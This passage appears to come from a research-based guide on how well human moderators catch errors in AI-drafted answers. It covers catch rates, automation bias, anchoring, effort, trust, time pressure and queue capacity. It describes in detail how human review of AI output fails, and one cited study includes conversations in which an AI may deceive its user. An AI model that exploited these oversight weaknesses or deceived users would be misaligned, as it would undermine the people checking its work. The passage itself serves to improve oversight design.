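| Outdated fact: old vaccination advice | Doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Knowledge of current advice | 25–35% |
| Omission: a child's ketoacidosis | Doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Medical knowledge | 25% |
| Omission: content missing from a summary | Clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | Comparison with the source text | 50% |
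| Unsupported claim: a correlation read as a cause | Technology staff (Ma and colleagues) | Knowledge of statistics | 25% |
| Unsupported claim: a cleaning step that never happened | Technology staff (Ma and colleagues) | Comparison with the code | 0% |
| Mixed errors in radiology reports | Radiologists in training (Shen and colleagues) | Close reading and medical knowledge | 52–53% |
| Mixed errors in radiology reports | Experienced radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Close reading and medical knowledge | 69–94% |
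| Wrong transcription | Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | Comparison with the recording | 91% (net) |

Researchers disagree about whether people find omissions harder to catch than false statements. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that they may, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems checking clinical notes were much worse at catching omissions than false statements, but they argue that this isn't true of human reviewers. Their evidence is the study by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. That study had only four wrong drafts, so a different choice of drafts could easily have reversed the result. Fox and colleagues call the comparison indicative only.

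It seems clearer that omissions are hard to catch even with the source at hand. The clinicians in the *CARE* study could consult the original record and were looking for missing information, yet they overlooked about half of it. A moderator who approves drafts from memory has less to go on. To spot a missing waiting period, even a moderator with the pension plan open would have to consider, for each condition in the plan, whether the answer should mention it.

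Outdated facts cause a different problem, because the moderator may check the answer against a source that is also outdated. If the AI took a rule from last year's pension brochure, a moderator who opens the same brochure will find that it agrees with the draft, and may approve the answer with more confidence than before. To catch the error, the moderator needs to know which document is current. The doctors reviewing the vaccination advice likewise needed to know the current guidance, since a doctor who had learned the old guidance would have found the draft familiar.

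Subject knowledge helps reviewers catch errors, as the gap between junior and senior radiologists shows, but knowledgeable reviewers still miss serious ones. Biro's doctors were all in practice, and most of them presumably knew the signs of a blood clot. In another part of the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the same 20 people had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI agent that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so the AI tended to invent that information from the same columns it then used to make the predictions. This made the model's apparent accuracy of about 90% meaningless. Fifteen people submitted a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed, even though they included four of the eight participants the researchers classed as experts.

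Moderators most clearly need access to a source when they check unsupported claims. Someone who knows pensions well might sense that "Most staff join within a month" is a strange claim for a benefits assistant to make, but would need the company's records to check it. The notebook experiment suggests, however, that access helps little if the moderator doesn't use it.

### Why the catch rates can't be averaged

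Biro's doctors caught about a third of the wrong drafts they saw. Participants in the notebook experiment also caught about a third of the errors, 54 out of a possible 160 across all eight defects. The second figure depends on which defects the experiment included, since 70% of people noticed one of them and nobody noticed two others. The similarity between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people catch a third of errors in general.

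The mix of errors at a live event matters in the same way. Suppose a moderator catches errors at the notebook's rates, 28% of those visible in an answer's wording and 5% of those that need a check against a source. If 15 of 20 wrong answers contain visible errors and the other five need a check, the moderator will catch four or five of the 20. If 15 need a check and five contain visible errors, the same moderator, working just as carefully, will catch about two.

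The studies also count different things. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is in the share of notes with at least one serious error, so a note with five such errors would still count as wrong if a reviewer fixed four of them. Other researchers report accuracy, which gives credit for passing correct items as well as for stopping wrong ones. If half of the items are correct, a reviewer who approves everything has an accuracy of 50% but a catch rate of zero. In the MEDEC test, which Fox and colleagues describe, two doctors judged whether each medical text contained an error, and they were right 81% and 69% of the time. The 75.1% for individual fact-checkers in the experiment by Jain and colleagues is also an accuracy rate.

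Calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many errors there were. Researchers who plant errors know at least how many they planted, but they have to find natural errors before they can count them. When two people marked errors in the same dictated notes for Zhou and colleagues, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had marked, although most of the disagreements involved minor wording. Fox and colleagues describe a study of AI-written notes with a much wider gap, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. A catch rate can therefore change depending on who defines and counts the errors, even if the reviewers' work stays the same.

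A catch rate also doesn't measure false rejections, which could differ greatly between two groups of reviewers with the same catch rate. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project reports how often Biro's doctors made one of the 14 sound drafts worse.

The range is more useful to an organiser than an average. A moderator who sees 20 wrong AI answers in a session would let about 13 reach the audience at the miss rate of Biro's doctors, and about two at the transcriptionists' rate. A moderator who reads drafts with no source open is in much the same position as the doctors, and should expect to miss closer to 13, even with plenty of time.

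## Why do reviewers approve answers they could have rejected?

Some errors get through because the reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot them. But reviewers also approve wrong answers on questions that they, or people like them, would have got right without the AI. Researchers have proposed four main causes: people anchor on the first answer they see, approving takes less effort than checking, earlier correct answers build up trust, and people doubt their own judgement. Effort and self-doubt have the best support. Seeing the AI's answer does influence people, but in an experiment with heart recordings, making them decide before they saw it didn't help. Trust matters too, though people seem to trust an AI from the start rather than learn to from its record.

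### Right without the AI, wrong with it

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with and without AI help on the same items. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, conversations in which an AI may have been deceiving its user, and tasks that a household robot should perhaps refuse. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

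One form of help showed people up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it.

Sonnet got about 1,370 items wrong. The unaided groups answered about 500 of these correctly, while the groups who saw the candidate answers got about 280 right. On the items Sonnet got right, the groups who saw the candidate answers gave about 190 more correct answers than the unaided groups. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown either.

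The other form of help used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into steps and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5% with this help, but on the questions Gemini got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The two results also share the same unaided group, so they don't fully confirm each other. But if the unaided people had just been more skilled, they should have done better on all the items. They did better where the AI was wrong and worse where it was right, as one would expect if the help drew people towards the AI's answers.

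Listing the right answer next to the wrong one didn't prevent errors either. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of people who chose a listed answer picked the right one in the deception task, and 16% did in a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Choosing at random from the three candidates would have been right a third of the time. The display didn't show Sonnet's ranking, so people weren't simply following it. They may have found the same wrong answer attractive, or the reason given for it convincing.

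One item from the task about preferred replies shows how a plausible reason can mislead raters. A user had asked about the harmful effects of music, and one of the two replies ended with a question about a film the user had watched. Sonnet's note called the question out of place, but neither Sonnet nor the raters had seen the earlier conversation. The user had preferred the reply with the question. All three raters without help also chose it, while all three who read Sonnet's candidates chose the other.

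An organiser could avoid this problem by collecting the human's answer and the AI's separately, then using whichever is more likely to be right. The unaided groups were right on some questions that Sonnet got wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been 78.0% accurate, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the answers using rules based on how confident the people and the AI were. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the two was more accurate alone.

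### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or number one sees, which can come from a machine or a person. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which the teachers could work out from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

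When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if the label named a colleague and 1.58 points if it named an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, too close to show an effect of the label.

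The teachers corrected less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it. But even when the mark carried a colleague's name, they fell well short of correcting it fully. Most of the remaining error was there under either label, so automation bias can't be the main cause. Anchoring is a likely cause, but the experiment can't measure its effect because every teacher saw a mark of 5 before marking the exercise.

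Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent and accountable. They asked teachers about this after the teachers had chosen their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision already made. The effect of the AI label was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. The differences between these teachers and their counterparts were uncertain. Even so, the results give an organiser reason not to assume that the most technically confident staff member will make the best moderator.

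If anchoring happens because people see the AI's answer before they have thought about the question, cognitive forcing should help. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising doctors. Each listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

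Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The other half listened, classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten recordings to 58.3% on the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants caught 58.3% of its errors on those recordings.

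On those last ten, participants who decided before seeing the advice were right 52.1% of the time, little better than chance, and those who saw the advice first were right 64.6% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that people go wrong only because they see the AI's answer first. It doesn't prove that deciding first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and results varied widely among them.

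The group that decided first also provides unusually direct evidence that people abandon correct answers. Their accuracy before they saw the advice did not decline significantly over the 40 recordings, but as the AI got worse, their final answers became less accurate than their initial ones. With only two possible answers, anyone who went from right to wrong had switched to the AI's answer. A moderator might likewise read "Can I join if I work part time?", remember correctly that the pension plan has a minimum number of hours, and then approve a draft that says everyone can join.

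Deciding first also doesn't help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper about self-diagnosis with AI, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers called false confirmation. A moderator who wrongly believes the plan starts in January will feel more certain after reading a draft with the same date.

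The study of heart recordings has several limits. It took place in a quiet laboratory, and participants had little information about each patient. The AI's accuracy only went down, so the effect of its errors is hard to separate from tiredness or other effects of the order of the recordings. A real assistant is also unlikely to fall from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 answers. In the last ten recordings, the researchers paired the sound with a picture of a different heartbeat as an extra sign that the system had failed. This could have made the sounds harder to judge with confidence, though it also gave participants another reason to distrust the AI.

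### Saving effort

In most moderation tools, approving a draft takes one click, while correcting it means finding the right answer and typing it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a difference in effort affects what people accept. They asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's suggestions and controlled which were wrong. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one.

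People who had to supply the correction accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers assigned this requirement at random, so the result is good evidence that the extra work caused the difference. The participants had the information they needed, because the table was in front of them. Bonuses for accurate work had no consistent effect, which suggests that an organiser can't fix the problem just by giving moderators a stronger incentive to be accurate.

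This finding should carry over fairly well to live moderation, because rejecting an answer creates the same kind of extra work. A moderator may have more of it, since they have to search a pension document and rewrite a sentence, not just copy a number from a table. But a moderator may also be more willing to do that work, because they may know the people who will act on the answer, while crowd workers have little at stake in emissions figures.

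Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes related experiments by Shaw and Nave, who use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave people problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Accuracy fell to about 31% when a chatbot gave faulty advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

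Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report that accepting the AI's wrong answers was more common among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning tests, or took less pleasure in thinking hard (a lower "need for cognition"). These are correlations, but they fit the idea that some people accept wrong answers to avoid the work of checking them.

Low effort doesn't fully explain why reviewers approve answers they could have rejected. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment that paid people to judge accurately whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI estimate, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own judgement. Some people in the other experiments may likewise have thought about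 the question and still deferred to the AI.

### Trust before any track record

If people trust an AI because it has been right, they should lose trust in one that keeps making mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and could change their answers after each conversation.

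In the first four conversations, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Chatbot right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
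|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The ten-point difference in the bottom row was small enough to be chance. In that row, the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer, so between 38% and 48% of people gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of.

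People did notice some bad arguments. In the experiment with confident participants, those who received no feedback gave way in 81% of the earlier disagreements in which the chatbot was right and 48% of those in which it was wrong. Yet the people who had resisted more of its false claims were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. They seem to have rejected individual answers without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

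People also sometimes adopted the chatbot's answers despite having a low opinion of it. In the first experiment, participants who had received feedback on an always-wrong chatbot rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI systems starts high and is lost through evidence of mistakes. In their fourth experiment, which compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers, GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements in the first conversation, before participants knew anything about its record, while the human advisers won 50%. In the main analysis, a record of right answers didn't significantly raise persuasion above its starting level. A comparison that accounted for whether the adviser was arguing for the truth did find a rise for GPT-5, from 74% to 90%.

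The experiment with emissions figures also suggests that reviewers' existing attitudes to AI affect how well they check its answers. Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task, and these predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall. Because the survey came first, the AI's suggestions can't have shaped people's answers to it, but sceptics may have differed in other ways that helped them.

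A moderator usually gets little of the feedback that made people more careful in these experiments. If a wrong answer about the pension plan goes out and nobody complains, the moderator has no reason to check the next draft more carefully. An employee who acts on the answer may not discover the mistake until months after the meeting.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. The chatbots were trying to persuade people and could reply to their objections, but a moderator normally reads a finished draft. In one experiment, one-line messages giving only the supposed correct answer changed 17% of answers in the fifth round, compared with 42% for conversations. A draft that includes a reason is probably more persuasive than a bare answer, but it can't respond to objections. Most participants were students who weren't paid for accuracy, and the researchers told them not to look anything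 up.

### Doubting one's own judgement

In all four of these experiments, the less sure people were of their original answer, the more likely they were to abandon it. Combining the results, Jones and colleagues estimate that among people whose original answer was right, a chatbot would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. The experiments did not assign people's confidence levels, so other differences between people could explain part of this pattern.

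Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter less. People who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right, but were no harder to persuade. Those with a high need for cognition were somewhat more resistant, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Few participants were advanced in any of the subjects, so the result may not hold for a pensions specialist.

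Self-doubt may also explain why participants changed correct answers about the heart recordings. Among the 24 who classified each recording before seeing the advice, confidence in that first answer fell during the experiment, although their accuracy didn't. Trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who repeatedly disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

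After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said its reliability had fallen. Participants got no feedback on which of their answers were right, so a disagreement with the AI could mean that either they or the AI was wrong.

Research on older kinds of automation suggests the same. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, who found that people tend to go along with an automated system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. So a moderator who thinks an AI is fairly reliable may defer to it on tax, a subject the moderator finds difficult, but overrule it on the company's own rules.

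Shaw and Nave found that access to a chatbot made people more confident even when its advice was wrong. Their participants were rating answers they had reached with the chatbot's help, whereas the doctors and students who lost confidence were rating their own classifications before they saw the advice. Both results can hold because a person can doubt their own first thought and then feel quite sure of the AI's answer. A moderator who does this could approve an answer they had been right to question.

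### People who trust the AI too little

Participants in the fact-checking experiment had the opposite problem. When the AI gave a confident estimate, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues traced this almost entirely to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but put too much weight on their own judgement.

People can shift their answers towards an AI's, and so accept some of its errors, but still shift less than they should to be right as often as possible. Participants came to the tasks with different levels of confidence. Ordinary people often feel able to judge whether a statement is true, while a medical student listening to a faint heart murmur may not.

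Making moderators more confident could therefore do harm. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were wrong on 45% of the initial answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, so the figure should be lower for a moderator's usual subjects. But confidence only helps moderators reject wrong drafts if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

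Overruling too many answers can cancel out the benefit of catching errors. In the earlier example of 200 answers, a moderator who reviews them all and has a catch rate of 60% corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If the moderator also makes 15 of the 180 correct drafts wrong, the audience receives 23 wrong answers, three more than if the moderator had approved everything.

Something similar happened with the heart recordings. In the first ten, the AI was still right 90% of the time, but participants using its advice were right only 81.5% of the time because they overruled some of its correct answers. Thirty recordings later, the same participants were accepting about 40% of its wrong answers.

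## What does time pressure change, and how many answers can one moderator check?

A deadline can make people accept more of an AI's bad answers, particularly if they see the AI's answer before working out their own. In the clearest experiment, the share of bad answers they accepted rose from 41% to 59%. Deadlines also limit how many answers a person can check. A moderator who spends 45 seconds on each answer could in theory check 80 an hour, but the wait becomes too long for a live session well below that rate. If 75 answers arrive each hour, they wait an average of 12 minutes for a decision.

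### Puzzles with a timer running

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to act as doctors to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. Two medicines could be correct, but the one that treated more symptoms counted as the best answer. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

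People under time pressure saw two timers, one for the whole session and one recommending 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, but people could keep working after that. A moderator can also take longer while the audience waits.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timers. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of the three kinds of help. A second-best medicine scores half a point.

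| When people saw the AI's answer | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| After giving their own answer | No | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| After giving their own answer | Yes | 55 | 44% | 76% |
| Never | No | 86 | not applicable | 66% |
| Never | Yes | 44 | not applicable | 51% |

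The rise from 41% to 59% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), though the smaller rise among people who answered first could be. "Bad advice" here includes second-best medicines, which someone in a hurry might reasonably accept. Swaroop and colleagues also counted every match with the AI's bad answer as over-reliance, although some people would have chosen the same medicine without help. The percentages therefore poorly estimate how many false answers a moderator would approve, but the difference between the two groups is good evidence that hurrying matters.

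Time pressure lowered people's scores by 15 percentage points when they worked without the AI, but hardly at all when they worked with it. Following the AI was a sensible way to save time because it was usually right. But a moderator's job is to catch the AI's errors, and people caught fewer of them when they hurried.

The smaller experiment gave a weaker result. Its 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's answer with the puzzle followed 51% of the bad advice without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). One likely reason is that people who started without timers worked slowly in their first block but, after a timed block, kept up the faster pace once the timers were gone. This made the untimed blocks a poor comparison, so Swaroop and colleagues gave each person only one condition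 in the larger experiment. If moderators behave the same way, they may not go back to checking carefully when a rush of questions ends.

People who followed the most bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the more trusting half's score from 55% to 70%, while the less trusting half did about as well either way. Swaroop and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

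### Pathologists with ten seconds

Time pressure may affect experts less than non-experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing wrong advice. Half of these errors came from the 280 estimates made with a countdown and half from the 280 made without one. But these errors were larger with the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 points without it.

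The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it isn't the share of the AI's errors that people accepted. When experts were right at first and the AI's advice was wrong, they must have switched to the wrong answer more than 7% of the time.

The two studies can both be right, partly because they measured different things. In the puzzles, people either chose the AI's medicine or didn't. The pathologists could move part of the way towards the AI's number, and on average they moved 48% of the way without the countdown and 54% with it (p = 0.017). Suppose the true figure is 40%, an expert's own estimate is 38% and the AI says 10%. The expert's final estimate would be 24.6% without the countdown and 22.9% with it. Both are below 25%, so each counts as one abandoned correct judgement, but the estimate made under the countdown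 is further from the true figure.

This small shift doesn't explain the whole gap between 19.4 and 27.8 points. With only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, chance could account for much of it. The equal counts are also weak evidence that time pressure made no difference, because with so few cases the study could easily have missed a one-third rise in the true rate.

The pathologists also had more relevant experience. More than half had over 15 years of it, and the more experienced ones relied less on the AI. Quick visual estimates are normal in their work, so ten seconds may have felt less rushed to them than a minute did to people solving unfamiliar puzzles. The researchers also note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of samples rather than a countdown on each one.

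Approving or rejecting a draft is more like choosing a medicine than estimating a percentage. But moderators who edit drafts can make the same kind of error as the pathologists. For example, if the pension plan requires 20 hours a week and the draft says 8, a hurried moderator who half-remembers the rule might change the number to 12.

### When people see only a glimpse

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. After answering, participants saw a face-recognition system's verdict and could change their answer, with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

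People switched answers in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second ones. Their first answers were worse when they had less time to look, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. The higher switching rate therefore doesn't have to mean that they trusted the system more.

The system was wrong only twice at each speed. On those trials, seeing the system's verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% of its starting level after a two-second look, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. People may have accepted more errors when rushed, but the differences were small enough to be chance, and this study, like the pathology study, had too few AI errors to tell.

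Time pressure can also stop reviewers from recognising an error, even when they don't trust the AI. *The PERFORM Study* tested trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology, who were right 73.2% of the time without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were somewhat harder, and adjusting for this raises the timed score to 56.5%. A moderator who would spot a missing waiting period in a minute may not spot it in ten seconds.

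Swaroop and colleagues also describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on how much people relied on the AI, but cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it. One explanation that fits both sets of results is that people in a hurry keep whatever answer they start with, which is their own if they have just answered and the AI's if they are moderating a draft.

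### Deciding first takes time

Cognitive forcing, or deciding before seeing the AI's answer, therefore looks attractive when time is short, but it takes longer. With the timers running, people who answered first spent 55 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw the AI's answer at once. At those speeds, a moderator could check about 65 answers an hour instead of 88.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that working alone before using a chatbot can backfire under a strict deadline. The researchers gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot at the start, throughout, only in the last third of the time, or never.

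With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start scored 3.80 on average, those who never had it scored 2.75, and those who got it late scored 1.86. With 30 minutes, people who got it late scored higher than those who had it early, 5.77 to 4.51. The differences between the 30-minute groups were less certain, but the effect of early access clearly depended on the time available. In the late group with 10 minutes, 38% said they couldn't use the chatbot effectively.

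The scores measured the quality of an essay, and the researchers found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented the documents. The experiment therefore did not test how well people catch false answers. But it suggests that a procedure that helps reviewers when they have enough time could leave them with an unfinished check when they are rushed.

People also hand more of the work to an AI when time is short. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with AI tools. They estimated that the tools saved an average of 45% of the steps developers would have needed without them in the one-hour group, and 31% in the four-hour group. The one-hour group also reused more of the AI's output directly. Yet the two groups rated their mental workload almost identically, so an organiser who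 asks moderators how hard they are working may not find out that they are cutting corners.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. This is a correlation, and people may have taken longer over the cases they found difficult. Still, an organiser who gives moderators more time should watch for correct answers being rejected as well as missed errors.

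### How many answers fit into an hour

Checking a single sentence can take minutes. In the first round of the Google DeepMind experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters without AI help checked 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In the next two rounds, raters received only sentences on which the AI was less confident, and most had some form of AI assistance. They checked 14.2 and 14.8 sentences an hour, or about one every four minutes.

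In the last round the rate was 13.0 an hour, or one every 4.6 minutes. Practice seems to have made the raters more accurate rather than faster. People working without AI help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round.

These raters had to search the web to check each sentence. A moderator with the pension plan open should be faster, while one who has to message a colleague in the benefits department may be slower. Answers to many event questions can be checked at a glance. But if a moderator receives only escalated answers, each should take longer than average, because those are the doubtful ones.

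*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple test of whether full review is possible. If *V* is the number of items, *L* the time that a proper check of each one takes and *C* the reviewer's available time, then

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Checking the 200 answers in the earlier example at 45 seconds each would take 2.5 hours. In a one-hour session, a single moderator could check 80 of them, or 40%. At the fact-checkers' speeds, checking all 200 would take 8 to 15 hours, so the organiser would need 8 to 15 moderators.

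Having a moderator check only the answers the AI escalates may not solve the problem. At the threshold Jain and colleagues used, the AI would escalate about 29 of the 200 answers. At 14.2 answers an hour, one person would need about two hours to check them.

### Why delays start before the moderator is full

A moderator can pass this test and still leave people waiting, because questions don't arrive at regular intervals. Queueing theory gives an estimate of the delay. Let λ be the average number of answers that arrive each hour, and μ the number the moderator can check in an hour of constant work. At 45 seconds each, μ is 80. The moderator is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time.

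In the simplest standard model, the average number of answers either waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ). At 60 answers an hour, ρ is 0.75 and the average number is three. If 60 arrive each hour and three are there at any moment, each must stay for 3/60 of an hour, or three minutes. In general,

average time from arrival to decision = 1/(μ − λ).

At 75 answers an hour, this gives one-fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes.

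| Answers arriving per hour | Share of time the moderator is busy | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to a decision | Still undecided after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 minutes | 4% |
| 60 | 75% | 3 | 3 minutes | 19% |
| 70 | 88% | 7 | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 75 | 94% | 15 | 12 minutes | 66% |
| 80 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing | keeps growing |

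Increasing the load by a quarter, from 60 answers an hour to 75, makes the delay four times as long because the moderator catches up more slowly. Suppose a few difficult questions leave a backlog of five answers. At 60 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour and is gone in about 15 minutes. At 75 an hour, it shrinks by only five an hour, so clearing it takes about an hour, and another run of difficult questions will probably come before then.

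The model assumes one moderator who reviews answers in the order they arrive. Answers arrive independently, at a steady average rate. Review times vary randomly around an average of 45 seconds, with many short ones and a few long ones. The model also assumes that nobody withdraws a question, the moderator never tires or speeds up, and the session lasts long enough for the queue to settle at its average length.

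Real sessions break most of these assumptions, which can make delays shorter or longer. If every check took exactly 45 seconds, the average delay at 75 answers an hour would be about 6.4 minutes instead of 12. A one-hour session that starts with an empty queue will also usually end before delays reach the long-run average. But questions often come in bursts. If the speaker invites questions and 40 answers reach the moderator within five minutes, clearing them takes half an hour, even if the rest of the session is quiet.

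The 45 seconds per answer matters even more. A moderator who works at the speed of the first round of fact-checkers, about 25 answers an hour, would take an average of 12 minutes to reach a decision with only 20 answers arriving an hour. Adding a second moderator to the same queue, with each taking 45 seconds per answer, cuts the average time to a decision at 75 answers an hour from 12 minutes to just under one.

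### When the queue is full

When answers arrive faster than the moderator can check them, some must wait, some must go unchecked or unseen, or each must get less attention. Suppose 100 answers arrive evenly over an hour, and 10 of them are wrong. The moderator spends 45 seconds on each answer and catches 60% of the errors they see. After an hour, the moderator has checked 80 answers and 20 remain unchecked. Suppose also, as in the table, that the unchecked answers contain the same proportion of errors as the rest.

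| What the moderator does | Wrong answers that reach the audience | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on until all 100 are done | 4 | The last answer is 15 minutes late |
| Holds back the last 20 | About 3 | 20 people get no answer, though about 18 of the drafts were right |
| Releases the last 20 unread | About 5 | No delay |
| Cuts each check to 36 seconds | 4 if the catch rate stays at 60%, 6 if it falls to 40% | No backlog, but possibly more false rejections |

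A moderator who hurries through every answer lets through fewer errors than one who releases 20 answers unread only if the hurried moderator still catches more than 48% of errors. No experiment has measured how far a moderator's catch rate falls when the time per check drops from 45 seconds to 36. In the alien puzzles, people rejected 59% of the bad advice without timers and 41% with them, but the timers also cut their time almost in half, a much larger cut than from 45 seconds to 36.

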